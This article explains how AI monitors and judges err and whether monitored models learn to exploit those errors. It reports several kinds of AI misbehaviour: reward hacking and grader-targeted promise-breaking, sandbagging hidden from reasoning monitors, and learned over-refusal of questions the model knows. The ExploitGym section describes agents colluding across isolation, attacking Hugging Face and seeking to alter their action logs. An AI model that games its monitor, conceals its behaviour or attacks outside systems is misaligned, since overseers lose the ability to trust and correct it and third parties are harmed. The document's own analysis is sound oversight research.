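# Can a monitored model learn where its monitor errs and act accordingly?

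## What a monitor's error rate means when the model reacts

An AI monitor is a system that checks an AI model's output or reasoning and flags, scores or blocks it. The model being checked is called the monitored model. During training, a monitor's score can serve as the reward that shapes the model's behaviour. After release, a monitor can stop an answer, hold back an action or send it to a human reviewer. Some monitors are ordinary programs, such as a script that runs the model's code against a set of tests. Others, called judges, are language models that read an answer and grade it.

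All monitors make mistakes, and developers usually report how often, based on a sample of outputs gathered in advance. That error rate applies to later outputs only if they resemble the sample. If bad outputs of some kind regularly get past the monitor, and the model is rewarded when they do, it may come to produce more of that kind, and its outputs will then no longer resemble the sample. Research on this problem began with spam filters and now centres on language models that developers train against judges.

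### Misses, false alarms and thresholds

A miss is a bad output that the monitor passes. A false alarm is a good output that it flags or rejects. The detection rate is the share of bad outputs that the monitor catches, so a monitor with a detection rate of 90% misses 10%. Measuring these rates requires a ground-truth check, which is a reliable test of whether an output is good, such as an answer key or an expert's careful review. Ground-truth checks usually take too many resources to run on every output, which is why developers use monitors.

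Many monitors produce a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. A stricter threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used judges that return the probability that an answer is correct. At the default threshold of 0.5, one judge accepted 70–80% of the answers from the models it was to train, many of them wrong. They then raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 35% of answers. At that setting an answer needed a score above 0.98, and the judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, which it had scored 0.96.

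Papers use "false positive" in two opposite senses. In *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of flawed reward checkers, "positive" means "accepted as correct", so a wrong answer that earns a reward is a false positive. In *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), "positive" means "malicious", so a spam message that reaches the inbox is a false negative.

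| Event | Plain term | Papers on judges | Papers on detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad output passes | Miss | False positive | False negative |
| A good output fails | False alarm | False negative | False positive |

### Why a rate from a fixed sample can mislead

Suppose a monitor catches 900 of 1,000 bad outputs in a test, and all 100 misses use a file format that the monitor reads badly. It catches nothing in that format. The format is a blind spot, a recognisable kind of case on which the monitor errs systematically. If half of the model's bad outputs later use the format, the detection rate falls to 50%, and if 99% of them do, it falls to 1%. The rate changes even though the monitor does not, because it depends on the mix of outputs as well as on the monitor.

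If the monitor instead missed bad outputs purely at random, each with a probability of 10%, no kind of bad output would be more likely to get through than another, and the monitor would still catch 90% of them. A model free to resubmit would still get through about once in ten attempts. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models against a checker for arithmetic problems that had both random and systematic errors built in. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. In another run, the checker also passed wrong answers that were close enough to the right one. Its miss rate rose to nearly 1 by about the fiftieth training step, after which almost every answer earned the reward and learning stalled. One error pattern led to a complete collapse in accuracy even though its miss rate started very low.

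The effect is older than language models. Dalvi and colleagues tested a spam filter on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. The filter weighted each word by how much more common it was in spam than in legitimate mail, and blocked a message when its total weight was too high. It missed 94 of the spam messages, a detection rate of about 80%. They then simulated spammers who knew the filter and could add up to 20 innocent words to each message. The filter now missed all 481 spam messages. It still raised only two false alarms, so a test on legitimate mail alone would not have revealed the problem.

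A second filter, built to expect added words, missed 93 messages and raised no false alarms. That recovery depended on the designers knowing exactly what the spammers could do and what they gave up by doing it. The recovery was also less complete against other tactics. When the simulated spammers swapped words for synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the filter built to expect the swaps still missed 164.

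A monitor's detection rate can also fall when no model is gaming it. Gupta and Joshi's survey reports a study in which a judge without an answer key caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model and 17% of those from a strong one. Neither model had trained against the judge, so the strong model's mistakes were probably more plausible. In another study they describe, a model was trained on programming tasks whose tests let some wrong programs through, and the share of such programs did not grow over 800 training steps. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm an error does in training depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can find and reproduce it. They note that nearly all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs, which cannot show whether a model can do this.

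### Two ways a model comes to act on a monitor's errors

Training can lead a model to exploit a monitor's mistakes even if the model doesn't intend to and has no representation of the monitor. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to one question and the monitor scores each. The training algorithm then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely, and those below it less likely. If the monitor mistakenly gives a bad answer a high score, training reinforces it as it would a good answer with that score. If a habit, such as a stock opening phrase, makes the monitor more likely to miss bad answers, the habit becomes more common with each batch of answers.

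False alarms can spread in the same way. One of Yue and Vance's judges rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. The model trained with that judge then answered "I don't know" for 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, on questions that never appeared in training. The researchers also replayed another judge's stored rejections to a fresh model with no judge running. The refusals appeared again, so the verdicts alone were enough to produce them.

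A model can also reason about its monitor and plan around it. This is harder, because the model has to represent that something is checking it, form a belief about what will pass, and act on that belief. But it doesn't need past rewards for the particular trick, so it could do this the first time it meets a monitor. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this disposition reward-seeking and count monitors in deployment among the graders a model might try to satisfy.

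Ordinary testing cannot distinguish a model that does whatever its grader rewards from one that does what its developers intend, because the two behave identically wherever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed the model's beliefs by training two copies of it on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty; in the other, these preferences are reversed. Each set covers both preferences because a model that learned only what the grader rewards might infer that its developers want the same thing. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

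The models were snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. This is good evidence that the late snapshot acted on beliefs about its grader, but the experimenters supplied those beliefs, so it is not evidence that the model had discovered a real grader's mistakes.

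Højmark and colleagues also review three more direct kinds of evidence:

- **Written reasoning.** On tests aimed at this behaviour, the o3 snapshots discussed their grader in 30–32% of transcripts. A model can act on a belief without writing it down, however, and what it writes does not always match what it does.
- **Actions.** Some snapshots searched for the grading script and read it. Training could reinforce that habit like any other that pays, so the action alone does not prove a plan.
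- **Internal activity.** Anthropic found signs of grader awareness inside Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading.

If selection alone produced the behaviour, it should build up as rewarded examples accumulate and change when researchers edit the verdicts, but not when they change only what the model believes about its monitor. Selection and reasoning about the monitor can also combine. The o3 snapshots became more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences as training went on, which suggests that training can select for the habit of thinking about graders. The distinction still matters in practice because keeping a monitor's verdicts out of training removes most of the selection pressure, but a model that can reason about the monitor may work around it anyway.

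### Best response and the order of moves

Theorists usually ask what an agent would do if it knew the rule, leaving aside how it learns the rule. The agent's best response is the behaviour that maximises its utility under that rule. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) defines this utility as the value of the outcome minus the cost of changing behaviour.

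A standard example comes from Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school. If a school admitted pupils by that number, parents could fill the attic with unread books, and the number would stop predicting anything. In symbols, an agent who starts at x moves to the point y that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y),

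where f(y) is +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and c(x, y) is the cost of getting from x to y. Passing from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so the agent moves only if the move costs less than 2. If a book costs 0.01 on this scale, a family that is 150 books short will buy them and a family that is 250 short will not. Hardt and colleagues call a learning method strategy-robust if the rule it produces comes close to the best accuracy that any rule could reach after everyone has responded.

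The order of moves is part of the problem. In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a rule, and the follower sees the rule and then chooses. Hardt and colleagues name the players Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, Contestant changes his features at a cost, and Jury scores a point if the verdict on the changed features matches the truth about the original ones. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) explains why spam filtering needs this order. Earlier work had let both sides move at once, which is safe for the filter's owner only if the spammer knows nothing about the filter when composing the message. A spammer who can send test messages and see which ones arrive can learn about the filter.

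A judge used in training fits the same order, since the developer fixes the judge and the model then changes over many steps. The fit is looser in other respects. Training only approximates a best response, and a language model's equivalent of a monetary cost is roughly the difficulty of moving it away from its existing habits, plus any reward it gives up on the way. Passing a monitor also need not be gaming, since a model may pass because its answers have improved, as the developer hoped. Podimata separates changes that improve only the verdict from changes that improve what is being judged, as when an applicant studies harder.

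A rule is hard to evaluate from past data when those it judges can respond to it after it is set. *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2020) gives a small example with two candidate rules, which can be thought of as spam filters A and B. Senders can alter their messages slightly to suit whichever filter is in use.

| Senders have adapted to | Error rate of filter A | Error rate of filter B |
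|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 20% | 5% |
| Filter B | 90% | 25% |

An owner who runs A and tests both filters on the recorded mail will find that B makes a quarter as many mistakes. After a switch to B, the senders adapt and the error rate rises to 25%, worse than A's 20%. B now looks even better by comparison on the recorded mail, because A would get 90% of the new mail wrong. Testing both filters on recorded mail therefore never shows that A is the better one to run. The owner needs to compare the 20% and the 25%, since each is a filter's error rate after senders have responded to it, and can learn these rates only by using each filter or by predicting the response.

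### From spam filters to judges

Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, trace the field back to the two papers on spam. Dalvi and colleagues modelled filtering as a game in 2004, and Brückner and Scheffer had the filter move first in their 2011 version. Hardt and colleagues, in a paper published in 2016, extended the subject from criminals to ordinary people with an interest in the decision, such as applicants for a loan or a school place, and named it strategic classification. From 2020, work on performative prediction studied the broader case in which using a predictor changes the data it is later applied to, and asked whether repeated retraining converges. The use of language models as judges then brought the problem into AI training, where a model responds to the judge. The experiments there are recent and narrow. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and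 Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and few of the trained models had more than 32 billion parameters.

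## What a model can know about its monitor's mistakes

To plan around a monitor's misses, a model must recognize a difference that the monitor does not, such as the one between a sound proof and a flawed proof that ends in the same answer. It must also know that the monitor does not recognize this difference. Without that knowledge, the model can tell good work from bad but has no particular reason to expect the bad work to pass.

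### Sources of knowledge about a monitor

A model can learn about its monitor most directly from a published rule. Benchmark papers usually describe how the scoring works, and a model may have seen them in training or may look them up. Theorists of strategic classification often assume full knowledge of the rule, which is realistic for a short formula, such as a credit score with five inputs. When the monitor is a judge, a model can learn from the judge's published instructions what it should look for, which is different from where it goes wrong.

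A model can also learn about its monitor's mistakes from rewards and blocks. Each one gives information about a single output, and a model in training receives a great many. What the model learns may be a habit rather than a belief about the monitor, and it covers only the kinds of output the model has tried.

If the monitor is a copy or close relative of the model, the model can also estimate the verdict by judging its own work. The evidence on how well models predict themselves is mixed. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, cites two experiments. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to predict their own behaviour better than another model could. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found no such advantage in the area they tested. Neither experiment shows how well a model can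 predict where a separate monitor will err.

### Perception as a partition

Mahran's paper offers a theory of what one agent can learn about another by testing it. An agent here is anything that receives an input and responds, so the monitor and the monitored model are both agents. P(s) is what an agent perceives when it receives the input s. Two inputs s and t are equivalent for that agent when P(s) = P(t), meaning it cannot tell them apart. Equivalence sorts all possible inputs into groups called cells, and the set of all cells is the agent's partition.

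The theory's one assumption is that an agent's response depends only on what the agent perceives of the input. A monitor's verdict is then a function g of its perception P. If P(s) = P(t), then g(P(s)) = g(P(t)), so the monitor must give the same verdict to every output in a cell.

Mahran illustrates this with a judge that grades worked solutions by their final answer alone. His version has ten possible answers, but two are enough to show how it works. Let the reasoning be valid or flawed and the answer be 8 or 3, which gives four inputs. Suppose that 8 is correct and that the developer wants valid reasoning as well. (Valid reasoning can still end in 3 if the writer slips when copying out the answer.)

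| Solution | Good? | What the judge perceives | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid reasoning, answer 8 | Yes | 8 | Pass |
| Flawed reasoning, answer 8 | No | 8 | Pass (a miss) |
| Valid reasoning, answer 3 | No | 3 | Fail |
| Flawed reasoning, answer 3 | No | 3 | Fail |

The judge has two cells, one for each answer. It could avoid the miss in the second row only by failing both solutions that end in 8, which would create a false alarm in the first row. Longer grading instructions do not help as long as the judge reads only the answer.

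A model that checks both its reasoning and its answer can distinguish four cases, since each can be right or wrong. It can recognise that its solution reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning and, if it knows that the judge reads only answers, can expect the solution to pass. A model that checks only answers can distinguish only right answers from wrong ones, as the judge does. It may submit the same flawed solution, but it cannot know that it is benefiting from the judge's failure to catch the flaw.

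### What a sharper model can hide

One partition refines another when each of its cells lies inside a single cell of the other. The careful reader's partition refines the judge's, because anyone who knows both the reasoning and the answer also knows the answer. A model with the finer partition can work out what the judge perceives by ignoring the extra detail, so it can behave exactly like an agent that never had that detail. Mahran calls this result emulation from above.

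He shows this with a test in which the judge sends a solution and accepts any reply that it cannot distinguish from what it sent. Given a flawed solution ending in 8, the careful reader can ignore the flaw and send back a valid solution ending in 8, and it passes on all four inputs. A model that reads only answers can send the same four replies, so nothing the judge observes shows which of the two noticed the flaws. A developer who relies on the judge's verdicts therefore cannot learn whether a model has noticed the judge's blind spot. Harder questions will not help either, unless the replies are read by a judge that can make finer distinctions.

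The reverse pretence fails. A model that reads the reasoning correctly but mistakes every 8 for a 3 cannot tell the two valid solutions apart. It must therefore give both the same answer, which the judge can accept for only one of them. The same happens with the two flawed solutions, so even the model's best answers fail on two of the four inputs. Mahran calls this detection from below.

Guessing helps such a model only a little. If its reply ends in 3 with probability p, it has probability p of passing when the input ends in 3 and at most 1 − p when the input ends in 8. The chance of passing both is at most p(1 − p), which never exceeds 1/4. If the judge sends each input m times and the model guesses afresh each time, the bound falls to 4^(−m), which is below one in a thousand when m is 5.

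These two results show that failing such a test is not a reliable sign of concealment. The model that misreads 8 fails even though it is hiding nothing, while the model that reads carefully but hides what it sees passes every time. Mahran recommends including honest but weak models when testing any method meant to detect concealment, to measure how often the method wrongly flags them.

### Added monitors and channels the model controls

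Suppose the developer adds a second monitor that reads only the reasoning. On its own, it cannot distinguish an answer of 8 from an answer of 3. Together, the two monitors distinguish all four solutions, including the flawed solution ending in 8 from the valid one. Mahran proves that, in general, an added monitor increases what a group can distinguish exactly when it separates some pair of inputs that none of the existing monitors can separate. A second judge that reads only answers therefore adds nothing to what the group can distinguish. Sampling the same judge many times can average out its random errors, but every sample fails to distinguish the same inputs.

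Mahran has a related result about what a model can misreport. He treats each source of evidence about the model, such as its answer, its written reasoning or a system log, as a channel. The model controls a channel if it can make that channel show anything. Suppose the model reached the answer 8 through flawed reasoning. A log that it cannot alter records the answer, and the model itself reports whether the reasoning was valid.

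If the model falsely reports valid reasoning, the log doesn't expose it, because a valid solution ending in 8 would have produced the same report and log. If the model instead claims that the answer was 3, the log contradicts it. In general, a model can pass off one situation as another only if every channel outside its control gives the same reading for both and the channel it controls gives different readings.

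This result depends on two conditions. The developer must check the channels against each other, since otherwise even a report that contradicts the log can go unnoticed. Changing one channel must also leave the others unchanged, which is doubtful for a model's written reasoning because the same computation produces both the reasoning and the answer. A model that alters its reasoning to conceal something may change its answer by accident. A log that the model cannot write to adds independent evidence, but asking the model to explain itself in text it already controls does not.

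### Limits of the theory

Mahran proves that a suitable behaviour exists but doesn't show that a model can find it or carry it out. To imitate a particular kind of agent, a model must know how that agent's behaviour appears to the monitor, and Mahran assumes that it does. This may be easy to learn if the monitor is a judge with a known, simple rubric, but if the judge is a large language model, nobody may know it, including the developer.

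The first requirement, that the model draw a distinction the monitor lacks, is also weaker than it appears. Mahran counts any way an input can affect a response as perception, including copying. A language model that can copy its prompt word for word therefore distinguishes every prompt from every other. By this definition it "perceives" the flaw in any proof it is given, even if it could never find the flaw. The theory leaves out whether a model has the ability to use a distinction.

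Mahran's cells also have sharp boundaries, whereas real perception is a matter of degree. Detection from below is certain only if the tester tries both members of a confused pair, and no one can try every input to a language model.

Finally, monitors also err on cases they can tell apart. The spam filter that Dalvi and colleagues tested registered every innocent word the spammers added, but still passed the messages. The theory can accommodate this if two outputs count as equivalent when they receive the same score, as Mahran assumes in one of his predictions. The partition then groups outputs by how the monitor scores them, not by which differences it can detect. To anticipate a miss, a model must then know how the monitor weighs the features it detects, which requires more knowledge than knowing which features it overlooks.

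### Mistakes that model and monitor share

A judge can miss a model's mistake without the model having anticipated it. If both attend only to answers, the model will sometimes submit flawed reasoning that ends in 8, and the judge will pass it. Neither will notice the flaw, so neither can report it. Mahran proves that an agent shown two inputs separately cannot discover from its own perception that it is confusing them. Only an agent that distinguishes the two can reveal the confusion. Models and judges do have overlapping weaknesses in practice. In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which Mahran cites, Goel, Strüber and colleagues found that judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own.

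The more a model resembles its monitor, therefore, the more easily it can predict the monitor's verdicts, but it can't detect misses that come from a blind spot they share. This suggests that the model best placed to anticipate misses would closely resemble its monitor but have information the monitor lacks. An example would be an agent that has a full record of what it did during a task and is monitored by a copy of itself that reads only the final report.

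If nothing in training rewards a mistake that the model and monitor share, the mistake should occur about as often in use as in testing, provided the tasks are similar. The error rate on a fixed sample is then a fair guide, as long as the ground-truth check does not share the mistake. It is not a fair guide to misses that the model can anticipate, because the model can choose when to rely on them.

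### How well language models guess a hidden rule

*How Strategic Agents Respond* (Xie, Rauch and Zhang, 2025) measured how well language models respond to a decision rule they cannot see. The researchers simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings. In each setting, a simple formula trained on real records scored every person between 0 and 1. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 then advised each person how to raise their score.

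The prompts described the person, the features the person could change, the goal and the cost of effort, but not the scoring formula. An effort of size e on one feature cost e²/2, in the same units as the score. For comparison, the researchers calculated a theoretical response from the scoring formula's slope, which shows how much each feature affects the score.

| Setting | Theoretical response | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
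|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Loan approval | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |

The figures are average increases in score. In four settings, every model achieved more than half of the theoretical increase, and some exceeded the full amount. In loan approval, no model achieved much more than a tenth of the theoretical increase.

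Xie and colleagues' results suggest why. The loan formula rewarded people for having more real-estate loans, and most of the effort in the theoretical response went to that feature. GPT-5 almost ignored it and advised people to reduce their debts and raise their incomes. That is reasonable advice for a borrower and would probably have worked with a reasonable formula. The models could use general knowledge to guess what a sensible formula would reward, but not to find where this one departed from good sense. A monitor's blind spots are departures of the same kind, so a model without feedback or inside information may find them hard to guess. However, this evidence comes from one setting with one odd formula, and the three models are no longer current.

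The theoretical response is also an imperfect benchmark. Under the paper's cost formula, the theoretical efforts cost about 0.5 in every setting, more than they gain in any of them. The researchers rescaled the slope to a fixed length before calculating the response, so the response is a better guide to which features to change than to how much effort is worthwhile. This helps explain how a model without the formula could beat a "best" response calculated from it.

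### Agents that tried to learn how they were scored

Agents with access to computers can investigate the rule they face, unlike advisers in a simulation. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known vulnerability and must exploit it to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and many agents that received one looked for a way to earn credit anyway.

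METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. METR evaluates AI models independently of the companies that make them. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and a record of the agents' messages. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks.

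The agents concluded from the published ExploitGym paper that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject even a correct flag if it was obtained in an unintended way. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had never implemented that check, and the flags would have earned credit.

The agents' false belief led them to treat flags that would have worked as unusable, but it also led hundreds of them to look for ways to make a flag appear legitimate. Some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk so that others could learn about the scorer. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. By July 13, when the period under investigation ended, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

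These agents had far more skill and persistence than a model that only answers questions, and they still got a basic fact about their monitor wrong. They had trouble with the second requirement, knowing what the monitor would overlook. The episode also shows that a model can do serious harm while trying to learn this, whether or not it succeeds.

The agents' understanding of the scorer was also incomplete in another way. At least 20% of those in METR's sample showed clear interest in altering the record of their actions, yet they seemed uninterested in disguising their written reasoning, which a scorer with the full transcript could also have read. METR does not know why, but one explanation it considers is that OpenAI tries not to train on written reasoning, so the agents may have learned that scorers ignore it. If so, they had formed a general belief about monitors from their past rewards.

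METR relied heavily on AI systems to analyse the transcripts and describes those systems as often unreliable, so its percentages are estimates. The evidence about motive is firmer because many agents explicitly discussed the scorer in their reasoning.

### Awareness of a monitor and knowledge of its errors

OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario it is in. The word comes from tabletop games, where players metagame by acting on knowledge their characters lack. OpenAI's researchers consider metagaming harmless in itself but necessary for getting around a monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers verbalised metagaming, in which the model writes out thoughts about how someone will grade or reward it.

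The tendency has not faded in newer models. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, reports more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages from the card saying that in some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

A model can know that a monitor exists and still know little about what it misses. Li, Phuong and Siegel (2025) studied part of this gap in *LLMs Can Covertly Sandbag on Capability Evaluations Against Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, which Mahran discusses. They told models to underperform on purpose while a monitor read both the reasoning and the answer. Some models did not know about the monitor. Others knew that it would read everything and were told to hide what they were doing, but did not know what it checked for.

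The monitor missed 2–6% of the attempts that succeeded in lowering the score when the models were unaware of it and 16–36% when they were aware, so it still caught most of them. Most of the models became worse at underperforming when they tried to hide it. Li and colleagues suggest that the two goals interfered with each other. Mahran's explanation is that a model that rewrites its reasoning to look innocent may change its answer.

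## Which of a judge's errors a model picks up in training

A judge's mistaken verdict, used as a training reward, may affect only the model's answer to the question being judged, or it may change how the model answers questions it has never seen. Which happens depends largely on whether the judge's errors follow a pattern the model can detect.

### Patterned and unpatterned errors

A judge's errors are patterned if some visible feature of the question or answer, such as its topic, length or opening phrase, predicts them. Otherwise, they are unpatterned.

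In the simplest unpatterned case, the judge errs by chance at fixed rates. Let m be the miss rate and f the false alarm rate. A good answer earns the reward with probability 1 − f and a bad one with probability m, so the average advantage of a good answer is

(1 − f) − m = 1 − f − m.

How strongly training favours good answers depends on 1 − m − f, where m is the judge's miss rate and f is its false alarm rate. For a perfect judge, this is 1. With a miss rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 20%, it is 0.5, so training still favours good answers, but more weakly. Gupta and Joshi use the same quantity to describe how random errors scale down the training signal. The model cannot change m or f if the errors are random, but if they follow a pattern, its choice of answers can raise m and lower f.

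A judge can make the same error consistently even if the error fits no wider pattern. It may accept a particular wrong answer every time, for no reason that applies to other answers. A model can memorise that verdict but cannot generalise from it.

### 814 training runs with known errors

Yue and Vance measured how far each kind of error spreads. They trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B (about 8 and 7 billion parameters), to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if the grader rejected it, while "I don't know" scored 0.5. Answering therefore had a higher expected score only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. Each training run went through 750 questions about five times and ended with a test on roughly 750 others.

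The graders included an answer key, five open judges about the same size as the models, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge. The researchers also built graders with errors they chose themselves, for example by copying a judge's recorded verdicts and changing a few. When two such graders differ in only twelve verdicts, a large and repeated difference between the models trained with them must come from those twelve.

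### Errors about single answers

Lenient judges rewarded some wrong answers, and the trained models kept giving them. To test whether this carried over to new questions, Yue and Vance compared how often each judge passed the wrong answers of the model it had trained with how often other judges passed the same answers. On training questions, a model's own judge passed them 34 percentage points more often. On new questions the difference was 3 points, only about 9% as large.

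The result was even clearer with a grader whose errors had no pattern. It used a formula to assign an arbitrary number to each pair of question and answer, and passed a fixed 35% of wrong answers based on that number. After training, the grader passed 83–85% of the models' wrong answers to training questions but only 35–36% of their wrong answers to new questions, which is the share expected by chance.

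Correct verdicts about single answers hardly carried over to new questions either. The baseline was the untrained model, which answered each question 32 times and abstained where its answers agreed least. On new questions, models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this baseline on a 0 to 100 scale, and models trained with Sonnet as the grader scored 0.3 points above it. The information from these graders was worth about one corrected answer per hundred new questions.

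The 9% figure depends partly on a penalty the researchers used in training, which keeps a model's outputs close to what it would have written before training. In two runs without that penalty, Llama models trained with a lenient judge answered 39% of new questions correctly, compared with 75% for the untrained model. In another run without it, a model answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted.

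### Errors about a kind of question

The training questions included seventeen about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Llama answered twelve correctly before training. Yue and Vance then tested it on 187 other former states whose capitals it could also name correctly.

In the main comparison, the grader was lenient and accepted about as many answers as the answer key did. When it accepted all twelve correct training answers, the trained model refused to name 5% of the former-state capitals it hadn't seen in training. When the grader rejected all twelve and nothing else changed, the model refused to name 90%. Each figure is an average of three runs. The highest refusal rate in any run was 13% with the twelve accepted, and the lowest was 79% with them rejected. In both cases, the model almost never refused to name the capitals of present-day countries.

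With a stricter grader, the researchers varied how many of the twelve it rejected. The figures are averages of two runs.

| Correct answers rejected, out of twelve | Unseen former-state capitals refused by Llama | Unseen former-state capitals refused by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Four wrong verdicts among 750 questions were enough to make Llama stop answering most questions in the category. The refusals in the top row reflect the grader's general strictness, since models under this grader abstained on well over half of all new questions.

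Models trained by one strict judge still knew the capitals they refused to give. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had refused. The loss was not visible in the overall figures, because the judges changed which answers the models withheld without changing how many. Models trained by strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per hundred new questions, compared with 26.6 for models trained with equally strict random rejections. Models trained on a majority vote of five judges also stopped answering questions about capitals, because the judges tended to reject the same answers.

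The models were also more extreme than their judges. At its strictest setting, one judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The model trained with that judge refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states. The reward scheme probably explains this. Suppose a model can tell what kind of question it faces but can't predict the verdict on a particular answer. Its average reward for answering is then the share of such answers that the judge accepts, while refusing earns 0.5. The model does best by answering every question of that kind if the judge accepts more than half of the answers, and by refusing them all if it accepts less than half.

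All of these are false alarms, and the models learned them without scheming. A model that had learned its judge's individual verdicts would have answered the capitals the judge accepts, because each would earn 1 instead of 0.5. But at the strictest setting, Llama refused 62–95% of those capitals, depending on the judge.

### Why patterns spread

Training adjusts the weights that made an answer more or less likely, and many of those weights also affect answers to similar questions. If a judge rejects a dozen answers about former states, the adjustments have that topic in common and push in the same direction, whereas adjustments from a dozen unrelated rejections have little in common except that the model answered at all. The judge is not there when the model responds to a new question, so the model can use only the question, its own confidence and what it has learned about questions of that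 kind.

The effect of repetition supports this explanation. Seeing the same question again was the main way models picked up the wrong answers that a judge rewards. The first repeat raised the share of such answers among a model's wrong ones by 12 percentage points, and by the fifth time the model saw a question, the rise was 24–28 points. Models did not need repetition to learn a judge's pattern of rejections. Those that saw 3,840 questions once learned it about as well as those that saw 750 questions five times.

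Yue and Vance placed the errors on one scale by dividing the effect on new questions by the effect on training questions.

| Error in the grader | Share of the effect that carries over |
|---|---|
| Passes wrong answers chosen by an arbitrary formula | 1% |
| Rejects correct answers on a random half of the questions of each type | 4% |
| Passes wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| Rejects the correct answers that a strict judge rejects | 17–27% |
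| Passes wrong answers that all the judges pass | 26% |
| Passes wrong answers if they are long | 67% |
| Rejects most correct answers on eight types of question | 77–87% |

Length carries over well because a model can lengthen any answer. The result in the last row also depends on how consistent the grader is. Rejecting 80% of correct answers to one type of question raised refusals on new questions of that type by 39 points, while rejecting 50% raised them by 10.

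In these experiments, false alarms depended more on the question than misses did. The judges' scores for different correct answers to the same question tended to be similar (a correlation of 0.61), and their scores for different wrong answers less so (0.36). A judge that marks one correct answer as wrong therefore tends to do the same with other correct answers to that question, whereas its misses depend more on the particular wrong answer. Raising the threshold made verdicts depend even more on the question.

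False alarms that follow no pattern can still do harm, because they reduce the expected reward for answering. If a model is right with probability p and the grader rejects a share f of correct answers, the expected reward for answering is p(1 − f), ignoring any wrong answers that pass. This exceeds the 0.5 reward for refusing only if p is above 0.5/(1 − f). On one set of questions, the answer key listed too few acceptable wordings, so the grader rejected about 38% of correct answers. This raises the confidence a model needs before answering is the better choice from 50% to about 81%. Llama refused 70% of new questions of this sort, and four of six Qwen runs answered "I don't know" to everything.

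### When a model can get round a false alarm

False alarms do less damage when a model can give the same good answer in another form. As an extreme case in their arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues used a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English. A Qwen model switched to Chinese and kept improving. An OLMo model stayed in English but added repetitive words that confused the language-detection program. Accuracy rose in both cases, though late.

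The model has no such alternative on the questions about capitals. "Belgrade" is the only correct answer for Yugoslavia, and "I don't know" is the next best answer for reward. Egashira and colleagues anticipated this exception. They point out that if a checker rejects every answer in one subject, the model gets no useful signal there and can at best stop improving.

### Which misses a model exploits first

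Most judges have several blind spots, and a model in training may exploit only one. Training reinforces a flawed answer only if the model produces it and the judge passes it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) therefore define exposure as the share of the model's answers that contain a flaw multiplied by the share of those that the judge passes.

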